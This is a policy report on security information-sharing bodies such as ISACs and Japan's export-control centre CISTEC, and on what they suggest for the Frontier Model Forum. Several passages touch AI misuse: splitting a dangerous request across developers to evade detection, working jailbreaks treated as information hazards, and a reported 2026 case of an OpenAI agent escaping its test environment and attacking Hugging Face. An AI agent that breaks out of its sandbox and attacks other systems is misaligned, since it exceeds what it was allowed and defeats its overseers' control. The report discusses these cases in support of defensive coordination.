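# Industry-funded bodies for sharing security information between firms, government and academia, and their use for frontier AI

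## What these bodies do and why firms pay for them

Some industries fund an intermediary body, a non-governmental organisation that passes security information between competing firms, government and researchers. Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC) has done this for export control since 1989. In the United States, the operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each of which circulates warnings of attacks within one industry. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a newer non-profit whose member firms build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), member firms Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025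 to share safety information and first tried the arrangement out among themselves.

An intermediary body, unlike a regulator, cannot compel a firm to hand over information or punish it for what the information reveals, and its founders usually intend this. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which led to the creation of ISACs, envisaged a center with "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions".

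The line between an intermediary body and a lobby group is less clear. CISTEC collects the opinions of Japanese businesses and passes them to the government, as lobbyists do. A fair test is whether the organisation would still have work to do if it stopped doing this. CISTEC would still advise exporters, train their staff and run its database, whereas a pure lobby group would have nothing left to do.

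Self-regulators write rules for their members and can fine or expel those who break them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats information sharing as a side benefit of having a private body govern AI developers. An intermediary body helps its members share information and may expel one who leaks it, but has no say over how they run their businesses. The drawback is that its staff can learn that a member is doing something dangerous and have no power to stop it.

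### The gap they fill

Someone who wants help with a weapon could split the request across accounts at four AI developers so that no single conversation looks alarming. Each developer would see only a quarter of the pattern. Cybersecurity defenders deal with this problem by pooling what they have seen. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the aim as letting "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". They add that pooling is most useful within one industry, because its members tend to face attackers who use the same techniques against similar systems. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, predicts that frontier developers will benefit in the same way. The size of the benefit probably depends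 on how often a technique that works on one developer's model also works on another's.

A firm that spots part of a pattern still has reasons to keep quiet. Johnson and colleagues point out that its security logs can show outsiders what it is able to detect. The firm may also worry about competition law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even where the fear has no good basis in law. He quotes Anthropic asking regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* concludes that firms have to share the information through a third party. Using a third party does not by itself remove the antitrust risk, since rivals who fix prices through an intermediary are still fixing prices.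 But the third party can limit the exchange to security matters and keep records that prove it did so.

Felstead puts more hope in direct agreements between developers, which he thinks can go deeper and bind the parties. He may be right that they can go deeper, but if developers make them in pairs, connecting six developers takes fifteen agreements, and adding a seventh takes six more.

Firms are also wary of the state. The FMF warns that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The FMF has an interest in saying this, because its members would face those penalties, but governments have long acknowledged the problem. In 1998 the White House ordered studies of the liability that firms might incur by sharing information. In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force was still discussing how infrastructure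 operators could come forward about attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

When a firm asks for a rule to change, officials cannot easily tell whether the change would help one sector or industry as a whole. In *CISTEC's Roles and Activities*, Ono (2024) says that CISTEC's members debate their separate requests among themselves and then give the government one request that all of industry can support. Ono is a former CISTEC researcher and writes as an admirer. By her account, CISTEC can do this because its members come from many sectors. A body of six AI developers would have a weaker claim to speak for anyone but its members.

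This does not fully explain why a firm would pay, because it could let its rivals fund the exchange and still get part of the benefit. Johnson and colleagues note that when some organisations act on shared warnings, they also protect others that did nothing, because the attacker has fewer ways in. Intermediary bodies give firms a reason to pay by reserving some services for those who do. Members of an ISAC receive its warnings directly. CISTEC gives firms a route to a ministry that they find hard to approach alone, and it earns more from its database, publications and seminars than from membership fees.

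### Why the information is awkward to handle

Much of CISTEC's work concerns dual-use technology, which METI, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, describes as usable for either military or civilian purposes. For example, a machine tool can cut metal for a civilian shipyard or for a navy.

Export control laws require a licence to send listed goods or technical knowledge abroad. Ono traces Japan's present system to the 1987 Toshiba Machine incident, in which a Toshiba group company had sent advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union without the necessary licences. Transfers of knowledge are harder to monitor than shipments of machine tools. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about export control at universities, points out that emailing a design drawing or teaching someone to operate an instrument can require a licence.

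The law also treats passing controlled knowledge to certain foreign persons inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, a laboratory in Tokyo may need a licence to teach a visiting engineer who works for a foreign government how to build a controlled sensor. Japan clarified its three categories of deemed export in May 2022 (Hamamoto, 2026, *Export Control for Universities*). Any intermediary body whose members employ people of many nationalities has to consider such rules before it puts controlled technology on a meeting agenda.

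The term "threat indicator" comes from cybersecurity and means a technical sign of an attack or attacker that others can look for. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a malicious email's subject line. Defenders can use an indicator without learning much about how to mount the attack.

An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. One example is a working jailbreak, a prompt that gets past an AI model's safeguards. Engineers need its exact wording to fix the model, but others could use the same wording to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* cites information hazards as the reason the Forum cannot publish some of the material it hopes to circulate. This problem is harder for an intermediary body in frontier AI than for most ISACs, because the useful part of a message is often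 also the dangerous part.

### Two kinds of work

An ISAC mainly circulates live threat information. According to NDISAC, the defence industry's ISAC, the US government described ISACs in 2006 as typically the "tactical and operational arms" of an industry's information sharing. Speed is important because an attacker can make yesterday's indicator useless by changing servers.

CISTEC mostly circulates rules, interpretations and compliance tools. An exporter can check whether a product requires a licence by working through a CISTEC parameter sheet, a form that compares the product with the controls. CISTEC renews these sheets once a year, and anyone can download them for a fee. The hard part is interpreting the rules correctly, and few of the people involved need to keep secrets or be on call at night.

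The two kinds of work overlap. CISTEC's database includes individuals and companies that an exporter may want to check before a sale, which comes close to threat information, and ISACs hold workshops and pass on good practice. The difference still matters to anyone using these bodies as a model, because CISTEC's long life is decent evidence that firms will keep paying for help with complicated rules, but much weaker evidence that they will promptly tell competitors about a break-in.

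Frontier AI also produces information such as a finding that a new model can help design a pathogen, which is neither an attack in progress nor a rule to interpret. The FMF's agreement covers what it calls "capabilities of concern", meaning AI capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

### How ISACs began and how they work

In his directive on critical infrastructure, signed on 22 May 1998, President Clinton told officials to encourage the owners and operators of infrastructure to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). He left its design to the private sector. The original idea was a single center, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. The government then asked each sector to organise its own, and some formed as early as 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Most are non-profits, and most give warnings around the clock.

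The White House proposed that firms send what they had seen to the center, which would analyse it, "sanitize" it and pass the result to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. The FBI's center could send information back to firms by the same route. Firms could still deal with the government directly.

In a simple case, a bank's security staff find a malicious email and send its subject line and the digital fingerprint of the attached file to their ISAC. Analysts there compare the report with others, remove the bank's name and alert the other members, who set their mail filters to block the message.

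Johnson and colleagues observe that anonymity may persuade organisations to share more, but that recipients may trust an unattributed report less and cannot tell whether two reports come from independent sources. A staffed center has an advantage over an anonymous mailbox here, because analysts who know who sent each report can tell members that two firms saw the same thing without naming either.

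Opinions vary on how well these centers work. The National Council of ISACs claims that many have shared usable information faster than their government partners, but it is a trade body judging its own members. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper by the information technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, acknowledges that people thought ISACs ineffective not long ago. IT-ISAC still believes the existing centers can handle AI-enabled attacks without the separate AI-ISAC that the US government proposed in July 2025. That seems right for attackers who use AI as one tool among many. The case is less convincing for what frontier developers know about weaknesses in their own models, because most of that information would be of little use to a bank or a water company but very useful to an attacker.

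### Sharing, reporting and responding

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In slides presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 and published by NIST, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes them as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
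| Direction | Between all parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Between all parties |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. In a case like this, incident response means stopping the agent and repairing the damage. Incident reporting means notifying a designated authority, which a law or an agreement usually requires. Information sharing would mean OpenAI telling other developers how the agent got out, so that they can fix the same weakness.

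The FMF takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It argues that if joining a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report, firms will rationally say less there, and the first things to disappear will be the near misses and odd signals from which others could have learned. The argument is sound as far as it goes. It also suits the FMF's members, who would have to do the reporting, and the events of 2026 show why voluntary openness cannot replace a duty. After the Hugging Face attack, CNA reports, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. (CNA is describing public disclosure; the firms may have told one another sooner.)

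The choice is also less stark than the table suggests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and distinguishes those run by regulators from those run by non-regulatory agencies. It also considers both voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds. A government can therefore collect reports through an agency that has no power to punish the sender, and an intermediary body can leave that work to the agency.

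### What a founder has to decide

Each of these choices limits the ones after it, so the order matters.

1. Who may join, who pays, and what members owe one another. A body that wants to speak for industry needs a broad membership. One that circulates dangerous material needs people who trust each other, and that usually means fewer of them.
2. What members share and how far a recipient may pass it on. The FMF warns that a vague mandate buries some participants in noise while the people who most need the information never get it.
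3. What legal protection the exchange needs under competition law, export control and liability rules. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to have their agreements in place before an incident, because nobody negotiates well during one.
4. How to connect the body to government and universities, and which officials may see what.
5. Whether to turn what the members learn into guidance and standards. If members must follow the guidance or face a penalty, the body has become a self-regulator.
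6. How anyone will know whether it works. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that favours a dedicated center for AI, expects firms to stay only if the center has clear governance, transparent decision-making and "demonstrated value to participants". Demonstrating that value to outsiders is harder when the exchanges are secret.
7. Whether to go ahead at all, which is easier to judge once the other six answers are on paper.

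## How Japan's export control center works

### From the Toshiba Machine case to CISTEC

Japan had controlled exports for forty years before CISTEC was founded. The government introduced its basic law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Act, in 1949. In 1952 Japan joined COCOM, a committee through which 17 countries coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. Such a licensing law depends on exporters to disclose controlled sales. In the Toshiba Machine case of 1987, the exporter had not done so, and its machine tools had gone to the Soviet Union.

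Toshiba Machine was a separate company from Toshiba, as Ono points out, but both belonged to the same group. Toshiba sold billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, televisions and stereos, so a breach by one affiliate could put far larger sales by another at risk. The 1988 US trade act introduced sanctions against foreign companies, according to *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi, 2016). Aoi, an adviser at the trading house Mitsui, describes export control as "political, multilateral, and event-driven", and Japan's next steps fit that description.

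The government amended the law, raised the penalties and ordered companies to set up internal compliance programmes, which are a firm's own rules and procedures for checking its exports. Firms now had to interpret a mix of cabinet orders, ministerial ordinances, notifications and guidance that Ono describes as extremely complicated. CISTEC opened in April 1989 with money from the ministry. Electrical appliance makers did more than any other sector to found it.

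State support ended in 2011. By then the law had given many more firms a reason to need help, as a CISTEC brochure (2018) shows. Japan introduced catch-all controls for weapons of mass destruction in 2002 and for conventional weapons in 2008, which require exporters to consider who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the goods, even when the goods are on no list. From April 2010 every exporter also had to follow a government compliance standard, and those without a proper system could face criminal charges. The ministry therefore withdrew its money about a year after it had enlarged the market for CISTEC's services, which probably made independence easier. A founder who wants a new body to stop relying on public money would need a similar source of demand.

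### Staff, money and committees

In 2024 Ono put CISTEC's staff at 60, made up of former officials, people who had worked in industry, and employees on loan from member firms. Borrowing staff is an inexpensive way for such a body to stay familiar with firms' daily practice, but those employees eventually return to firms that compete with other members.

The annual budget was about 8 million dollars, with 40 per cent from membership fees and the rest from the database, publications, seminars and other services. Ono counts 64 university members and 700 associated members, CISTEC's name for the companies that support it. The 700 appears to be rounded, since CISTEC had 677 associated members at the end of March 2024, according to its annual report (*2023年度 事業報告書*). Fees therefore average somewhat more than 4,000 dollars a member, which most exporters could pay without much debate. In an industry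 of six firms, each would have to pay far more to raise the same total.

Volunteers from member companies do much of CISTEC's work. About 1,600 of them sit on its committees, roughly 27 for every CISTEC employee. A top-level Security Export Control Committee oversees two boards. One has three committees, on policy, the legal system and foreign regulations. The other has six, which cover groups of goods such as electronics and advanced materials. The committees set up subcommittees and working groups as needed, where members of rival firms exchange information.

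Member firms share some moderately sensitive information with one another. In the year to March 2026, nine firms described their practices to a subcommittee on self-management, and one session dealt with a recent METI inspection of a member's premises. Members use these sessions to find the *sōbakan*, roughly the going rate, for how much checking is enough. CISTEC's *2025年度 安全保障輸出管理調査報告書 制度・手続編* (2026), the committees' annual report on rules and procedures, records several such exchanges. A firm risks little by taking part, since competitors cannot win its customers by learning how it prepares for an inspection.

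### How a request reaches the ministry

An exporter that repairs an instrument for a foreign customer may find that sending it back requires more paperwork than the risk seems to justify. The firm could write to METI on its own, but it can also report the problem in a survey that CISTEC's committees run at the start of their year, or have a volunteer from the firm raise it in person.

During 2025, a subcommittee on rules and procedures turned individual firms' complaints of this sort into proposals covering whole classes of shipments. Its members compared Japan's licence exceptions and bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, with the equivalent American rules. They chose three kinds of transaction that seemed relatively harmless: returns, temporary exports, and sales mainly to the countries for which Japan's controls are lightest, especially sales to subsidiaries controlled by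 a parent company. For each, they considered what could go wrong and how to prevent it, then set out the present rule and the change they wanted.

CISTEC filed the request with METI on 24 February 2026. The parent committee went through its normal channel to the ministry, and a separate working group argued for the same request. METI officials had attended that working group since its second meeting, so the ministry had some warning of what industry wanted. The board overseeing the work met on 4 March, only eight days after the filing, and CISTEC records no reply by then.

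In another exchange that year, CISTEC put members' questions to METI's inspectors about a revised checklist, which firms with registered compliance programmes were due to file in July 2025. It then held a joint meeting with the inspectors and an association of machinery exporters on 20 June. By 3 July METI had added its answers to the instructions on its website, where firms outside CISTEC could also read them without having contributed to the cost of getting them.

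Changes to the law take longer. CISTEC filed requests about defence exports in the 2022 and 2024 financial years. In the 2025 financial year the government created a bulk licence for basic technical information shown at exhibitions and relaxed the rules for certain returns. CISTEC says its requests contributed, which is plausible, but the government had already decided to revise its defence export policy. A 2019 request about how the rules should treat the end user of an export was still on the committees' follow-up list six years later.

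CISTEC also handles members' disagreements with officials. Its plan for the year, *2025年度 事業計画書* (2025), includes a desk for members who think an official has departed from an earlier reading of the law or imposed an excessive burden. CISTEC then tries to settle the matter before the new reading spreads to other firms. A company that depends on METI for its next licence may well prefer to have CISTEC raise the complaint.

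### Classifying a machine tool

Before applying for a licence, a firm has to know whether it needs one. Checking a product against the control list is called classification, and the exporter is responsible for the result. Machine tools are a good test case because they are "sensitive goods in security export control", according to the *Webinar Invitation on Export Controls for Japanese Machine Tools* (2025) from JMTBA, the Japanese machine tool builders' association.

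CISTEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the two main forms that CISTEC publishes for the job. The parameter sheet is a flow chart in which the exporter answers a series of technical questions, following the arrows to a result. The item-by-item table sets out the wording of the law and covers every controlled item. Neither is an official form, but Japanese customs officers often ask exporters for one or the other.

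The flow chart is easier to use but covers only Japan's main exports. CISTEC's seven sheets deal with advanced materials, ingredients for chemical agents, electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, acoustic sensors and radar, and a further group of chemicals. None covers machine tools, so a firm with an order for a milling machine would probably use the item-by-item table, together with CISTEC's guide to materials processing. The reasoning is the same as on a parameter sheet, except that the firm has to work through the legal text on its own.

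The Japanese firm would begin by collecting facts about the machine. Singapore Customs' *Product Questionnaire A-2 Machine Tools* (2025) gives an idea of the detail involved. It has spaces for the manufacturer, brand, model and serial number of both the machine and the numerical control unit that steers it, and for whether the machine turns, mills or does both. The firm would then compare the machine's performance, such as how precisely it positions the cutting tool, with the limits in the current list.

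The check has to use the current version of the law. METI's *Compilation of Near Miss Incidents Related to Security Export Control* (2023) describes a researcher who checked a technology against an old downloaded copy and concluded that it was free of controls, when the law then in force required a licence. In another case, a university was about to export drones as uncontrolled goods when it turned out that some of their components were on the list. The milling machine's maker would also have to check the components inside its own product.

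If the machine exceeds the limits, the firm applies to METI for a licence. If it does not, the firm must still consider the buyer and the intended use under the catch-all controls. It then attaches the completed form to the shipment.

Firms that need help can pay CISTEC for a consultation, for which it has charged non-members about 10,000 yen an hour. They can also pay for an adviser to check their classification and issue a certificate. CISTEC handled 323 of these checks in the year to March 2024, up from 285 the year before, and about two thirds were for small and medium-sized firms. The certificates are voluntary, so the growth is some evidence that firms find the service useful.

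CISTEC also publishes a list of integrated circuits classified by their manufacturers, which must meet its conditions to take part. Exporters attach the list to their shipments instead of a new form. In March 2024 it held 139,458 entries from 31 companies, and every customs office in Japan could search it. Anyone exporting a listed chip can use the manufacturer's classification, but still has to consider the catch-all controls.

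### The model programme, screening and training

CISTEC also writes a model compliance programme, a set of clauses and forms that a firm can adapt as its internal rules. CISTEC's volunteers had to revise the programme in 2025 because wider catch-all controls would take effect on 9 October. After METI checked the text, CISTEC posted a new version on 8 August and a corrected one on 11 September. It pressed METI to explain the new rules, and METI published questions and answers on 25 September, two weeks before firms had to comply.

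The committees send drafts of several handbooks to METI for review before printing, so readers can be fairly sure that the regulator does not object to the advice. The review also makes it awkward for the committees to write that the regulator has misread the law.

Members can check buyers against a database called CHASER. In March 2024 it held 20,724 entries that CISTEC had compiled and 49,015 from denied-party lists and similar sources. According to its 2025 plan, CISTEC gathers such information from published material, commissioned research, outside databases and trade exhibitions. The plan does not list members' own reports of suspicious buyers as a source, and nothing in it suggests that CHASER will promptly warn a firm's competitors when the firm turns away a doubtful order.

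CISTEC earns money from training, which reaches well beyond its members. In the year to March 2024, its live online courses drew 5,478 participants and it sent out lecturers 77 times. It also sets examinations and certifies those who pass, and 1,391 people took a trial online version of the most basic one that year. Firms that pay the larger membership dues pay less for courses. A one-day course on screening transactions cost associated members 4,400 yen and everyone else, including university members, 8,800 yen (CISTEC, *2025年度 安全保障貿易管理研修会 Webライブ配信セミナー 実務演習コース*, 2025).

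CISTEC also teaches government staff to recognise controlled goods. A three-day course in January 2024 had 92 attendances from nine organisations. Ministries rotate their staff, so CISTEC, with its many engineers on loan, may know the products better than the officials who regulate them.

Non-members also use the advice service heavily. CISTEC received 1,265 requests for advice in the same year, about half of them on classification. Of the 367 requests it handled by video meeting, 236 came from non-members.

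### Work abroad

Japanese firms have to follow foreign export controls as well as Japan's, since American rules can apply to goods a Japanese company sells to a third country. CISTEC sends delegations to the United States and Europe in alternate years and to Asian countries every year. Its American delegation in the year to March 2026 met 21 organisations. CISTEC's *Export Basics* page also lists comments it submitted to the US Commerce Department in January 2023 on cooperation between Japan and the United States.

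Its most visible project is the Asian Export Control Seminar, which began in 1993. METI and the foreign ministry co-host it. About 130 people from more than 30 countries, regions and international organisations attended the 32nd seminar, held in Tokyo from 3 to 5 February 2026, according to METI's *32nd Asian Export Control Seminar Held* (2026). Officials from Bangladesh, Cambodia, Laos and elsewhere described the systems they were building, and other sessions covered licensing, enforcement and the transfer of knowledge by intangible means. The heads or chairs of the four main international control regimes also spoke.

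Japanese exporters have a commercial interest in this outreach. If a neighbouring country has weak controls, a buyer can route goods through it, and competitors there can make sales that a Japanese firm would have to refuse. It is harder to tell whether the seminar leads any country to change its law. METI says the seminar strengthened participants' networks, but organisers usually report results of this kind.

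### Universities

CISTEC opened a separate membership for universities in March 2009, twenty years after it was founded. Members receive two free copies of its basic handbooks and of its journal, under rules last revised in April 2023 (CISTEC, 2023). They can also use a university version of the buyer database. CISTEC (2025) listed 68 members in November 2025, up from 64 in March 2024, including the National Defense Academy and a few research organisations.

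Helping universities is a small part of what CISTEC does. In the year to March 2024 it answered 28 requests for advice from universities and gave eight lectures at seminars for them. METI does much more for universities. It has held briefings for them since 2006, according to its *令和7年度 大学等向け安全保障貿易管理説明会* (2025). In the 2022 financial year its advisers carried out 283 visits and consultations at 107 universities and research institutes, which is more than the number of universities that were CISTEC members. The visits are free. Nomura Research Institute, a consulting firm, ran them under contract in the year to March 2026, according to METI's *大学・研究機関における安全保障貿易管理体制の運用改善・構築を支援するためのアドバイザー派遣事業のご案内* (2025).

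The near-miss collection illustrates why universities need the help. It contains 38 cases in which someone caught a mistake before it led to an illegal export. Many involve people who knew that controls existed but misjudged when the controls applied.

Several academics relied on the exemption for public knowledge, which covers technology that is already public or that presenting it will make public. One assumed that any talk at an international conference would qualify, but the export control office found that only researchers from universities and companies would attend and that the papers would be confidential. Another academic combined a conference talk with private discussions about a joint project, which would have involved unpublished information covered by the control list. METI advises universities not to leave such judgements to the academic alone.

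Others checked the wrong thing or checked too late. An academic who wanted a foreign company to make a prototype microwave circuit looked under electronics and found no control, but his technical data needed a licence under the telecommunications heading. The approval came a few months behind schedule. Another learned that a colleague at a different university had easily obtained permission for a trip to a country of concern, so he applied just before his own departure. His university did not have time to review his application properly and told him to cancel.

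Universities sometimes discovered the problem only through paperwork filed for another purpose. A foreign academic in Japan emailed information about an analysis tool to a researcher abroad without asking anyone, and his university noticed when he later applied to host that researcher. The information turned out not to be subject to export controls, but nobody knew that when he sent it. METI concludes that export checks work better when they are part of procedures staff already follow, such as those for foreign travel, admitting students and starting joint research.

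METI chose these cases for teaching, and universities can report only the near misses they notice, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. They do suggest that sending out handbooks is not enough, because in many of them a handbook would have helped only if the academic had thought to consult it.

### Whether others should copy it

Ono, a former CISTEC staff member, recommends it as "a unique model" that other countries could adapt. *Export Control in Japan and CISTEC* (Riko, 2017) is also favourable, and credits CISTEC with good communication between industry, government and academia and eventually a high level of awareness in Japan. Most of the figures on CISTEC's activities come from its own reports. They are probably accurate, but they only count courses, members and requests. Someone deciding whether to build a similar body would also want to know whether fewer dangerous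 goods reached the wrong buyers.

That is hard to establish, because CISTEC never operated alone. Tougher penalties and compulsory compliance programmes came shortly before it, and METI itself inspects firms and, since 2006, has briefed universities. A Japanese exporter today may be careful because CISTEC taught its staff well or because its directors fear prosecution. Ono does not count violations before and after 1989 or compare Japan with a similar country that lacked such a body. Comparing members with non-members would not settle the question either, since careful firms are more likely to join.

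There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that exporters value what CISTEC sells. It has operated without state support since 2011, and much of its income comes from customers who could use another provider or do the work themselves. About half of its audit clients in the year to March 2024 had used the service before, though there were only 11 audits. METI also acts on some of the committees' requests, and can act within weeks on small practical matters.

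Former METI officials work at CISTEC, current ones attend some of its working groups, and the ministry reads its handbooks in draft. This closeness must be part of why the ministry considers CISTEC's requests, but it would also make the arrangement harder to copy in a country where firms distrust their regulator or the public would see it as capture. CISTEC asks the government to simplify complicated rules, but it also earns money by explaining them, so it has an incentive to push less hard for simplification. Its record of requests gives no sign that it has done so.

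A larger limit is that hardly any of the information CISTEC shares would embarrass the firm that supplied it or help an attacker who read it, though exporters need it. CISTEC can be quick. It issued 322 database update notices in the year to March 2024, about six a week, which covered new laws, sanctions and lists. According to CISTEC's contents list, the journal's November 2025 topics included undersea cables, stablecoins and the previous month's US-China summit.

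CISTEC's work on AI so far has treated it as an office tool or as a technology subject to export controls, and it also hasn't required any company to tell its competitors what is wrong with its own model. A subcommittee held seven meetings in the year to March 2026 on what AI could do for export control staff, with talks from a consulting firm and three software vendors. It concluded that AI could save time but that a person should make the final decision, and it asked CISTEC to set rules so that members could use its database with their own AI tools. Other volunteers wrote advice on managing the use of generative AI, and a revised handbook was to explain when using AI might amount to transferring controlled technology. At the February 2026 seminar, a think-tank expert discussed export controls on AI and the use of AI in licensing.

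## Choosing members, funding and rules of contribution

### A small circle or a wide one

CISTEC can admit almost any exporter, because a handbook on licensing does little harm if misused. A body that circulates working jailbreaks has to consider what each new member would do with them, and whether existing members would still speak freely once that firm joined.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) limited its sharing agreement to its own member firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A small group of developers with similar models can describe weaknesses to each other without much explanation, and if something leaks, there are few possible sources. But xAI and DeepSeek also build advanced general-purpose models, and neither belongs to the FMF. If someone splits a dangerous request across four developers and two of them are outside the FMF, its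 members can see only the parts sent to the other two.

Cloud providers would supply some of the information that AI developers lack. A provider may notice a customer running a stolen model, which the model's developer could not see. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both cloud providers and members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum already has some access to this information. Smaller providers would add more, but their customers expect them to keep workloads confidential.

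Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can run them. They benefit most from warnings they receive before release, because they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They can do little about a new jailbreak reported after release, so sending them such reports adds a risk of leaks for little benefit.

It is harder to decide whether to admit foreign firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the FMF to share information on adversarial distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of another firm's model, at scale and against that firm's terms of service. The three firms chiefly suspect Chinese competitors. A Chinese developer could probably tell them about attackers they never see, but they could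 hardly discuss distillation with that developer present. Admitting a European or Canadian developer would raise fewer difficulties.

Universities find many of the weaknesses that developers need to know about, but academics make their careers by publishing them. Even CISTEC, whose material is much less sensitive, was slow to admit universities. A university can still report what it finds and receive help in return without seeing every other member's reports.

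Some organisations avoid the choice by having several classes of member. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents, reached 305 members in less than a year by offering Gold, Silver and Associate tiers. Its members include a Canadian bank, the Chinese company Ant Group and research institutions. It is a limited model for a body that shares security information, because the foundation wants everyone to read its standards and loses nothing by admitting another member.

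In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The advantage of separating access to information from membership is that a rival could join the exchange without getting a seat on the board. But this might annoy the members who pay for the exchange, unless the newcomers also contribute information or money.

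Most founders should probably set up a small inner group for hazardous material and a larger group for warnings from which analysts have removed dangerous detail. They should agree in advance on how a firm moves from one group to the other, because otherwise each applicant will have to negotiate with its competitors.

### The Frontier Model Forum's members and board

Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum's members were still the six firms that had signed the sharing agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

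There is no sign that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has admitted a new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, which was still the latest admission on its *Publications* page in September 2026. In November the FMF released a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) covered on the 10th. Five members supplied supporting statements for the FMF's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Meta did not, but this is weak evidence that it has left.

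An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of taking safety seriously, and intend to contribute to the FMF's work. A more detailed 2024 version of the FMF's *Membership* page required members to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to society, show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, and promise funding for at least three years.

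The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A developer that trails the leaders by somewhat less than a year can therefore qualify. The safety condition is more open to dispute, and the criteria do not specify who judges an applicant's record or whether a rejected firm can appeal.

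The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax class for business associations. These associations exist to promote their members' common business interests and may lobby for them. The FMF has its own policy against lobbying, which a future board could presumably reverse.

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) appoints one director, according to the FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of American non-profits. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each firm. Four work in policy or public affairs. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director of AI and machine learning at Amazon's cloud business.

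### What a small membership does to the budget

CISTEC's 764 members pay 3.2 million dollars in total, or about 4,200 dollars each on average. Six members splitting the same total equally would each pay about 533,000 dollars.

The FMF's accounts suggest that each member pays a flat fee of 500,000 dollars a year, though they do not break the dues down by firm. The FMF took in 2 million dollars in the 2024 financial year, for most of which it had four members, and 3 million in 2025, when it had six. In June 2024 members owed it exactly 500,000 dollars, which looks like one late payment.

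American AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so they can easily afford such a fee. A founder should worry more about the bargaining power that members gain by paying it. CISTEC loses on average about an eighth of one per cent of its fees when a member leaves, whereas a body with six members would lose a sixth, and the other five would have to pay 640,000 dollars each to fill the gap. Members would have this power even if none of them left, because the director of a small organisation can work out how much money it would lose by offending one.

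Several members may also leave at once. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning this body, which would be separate from the FMF. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the hoped-for launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. Neither article says the plan requires them to leave the FMF. If they decided that one such body was enough and left the FMF, it could lose half its fees at once.

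Income from services, on which CISTEC relies, would make the FMF less dependent on any one firm. In its first year, the FMF earned only 1,096 dollars from sources other than dues. It could sell training to companies that build products on frontier models, or charge evaluators for test questions. But its most valuable material is too dangerous to sell, so if it relied on sales, it would gradually spend more of its time on less sensitive work.

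Multi-year pledges are simpler. The FMF's three-year minimum stops a member from leaving after one disagreement, but it only postpones the problem if everyone signs at the same time. If the founding firms made this pledge in 2023, theirs ran out in 2026, while Amazon's and Meta's would last until 2027. A new body could stagger the end dates and require a year's notice of withdrawal after that. It could also build a reserve. The FMF spent only $1.03 million of its first $2 million, which left it with nearly enough to cover another year at the same rate. About a fifth of that first year's spending went on lawyers, before the members had signed any agreement to share information.

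A levy makes payment compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, also runs the electricity industry's ISAC and pays for it largely through charges that federal regulators approve. This arrangement gives the ISAC a steady income, but NERC can penalise the firms whose reports the ISAC seeks, so it has to keep the ISAC's information away from its enforcement staff. A levy for frontier AI would need legislation, and it would compel developers to pay but not to share information.

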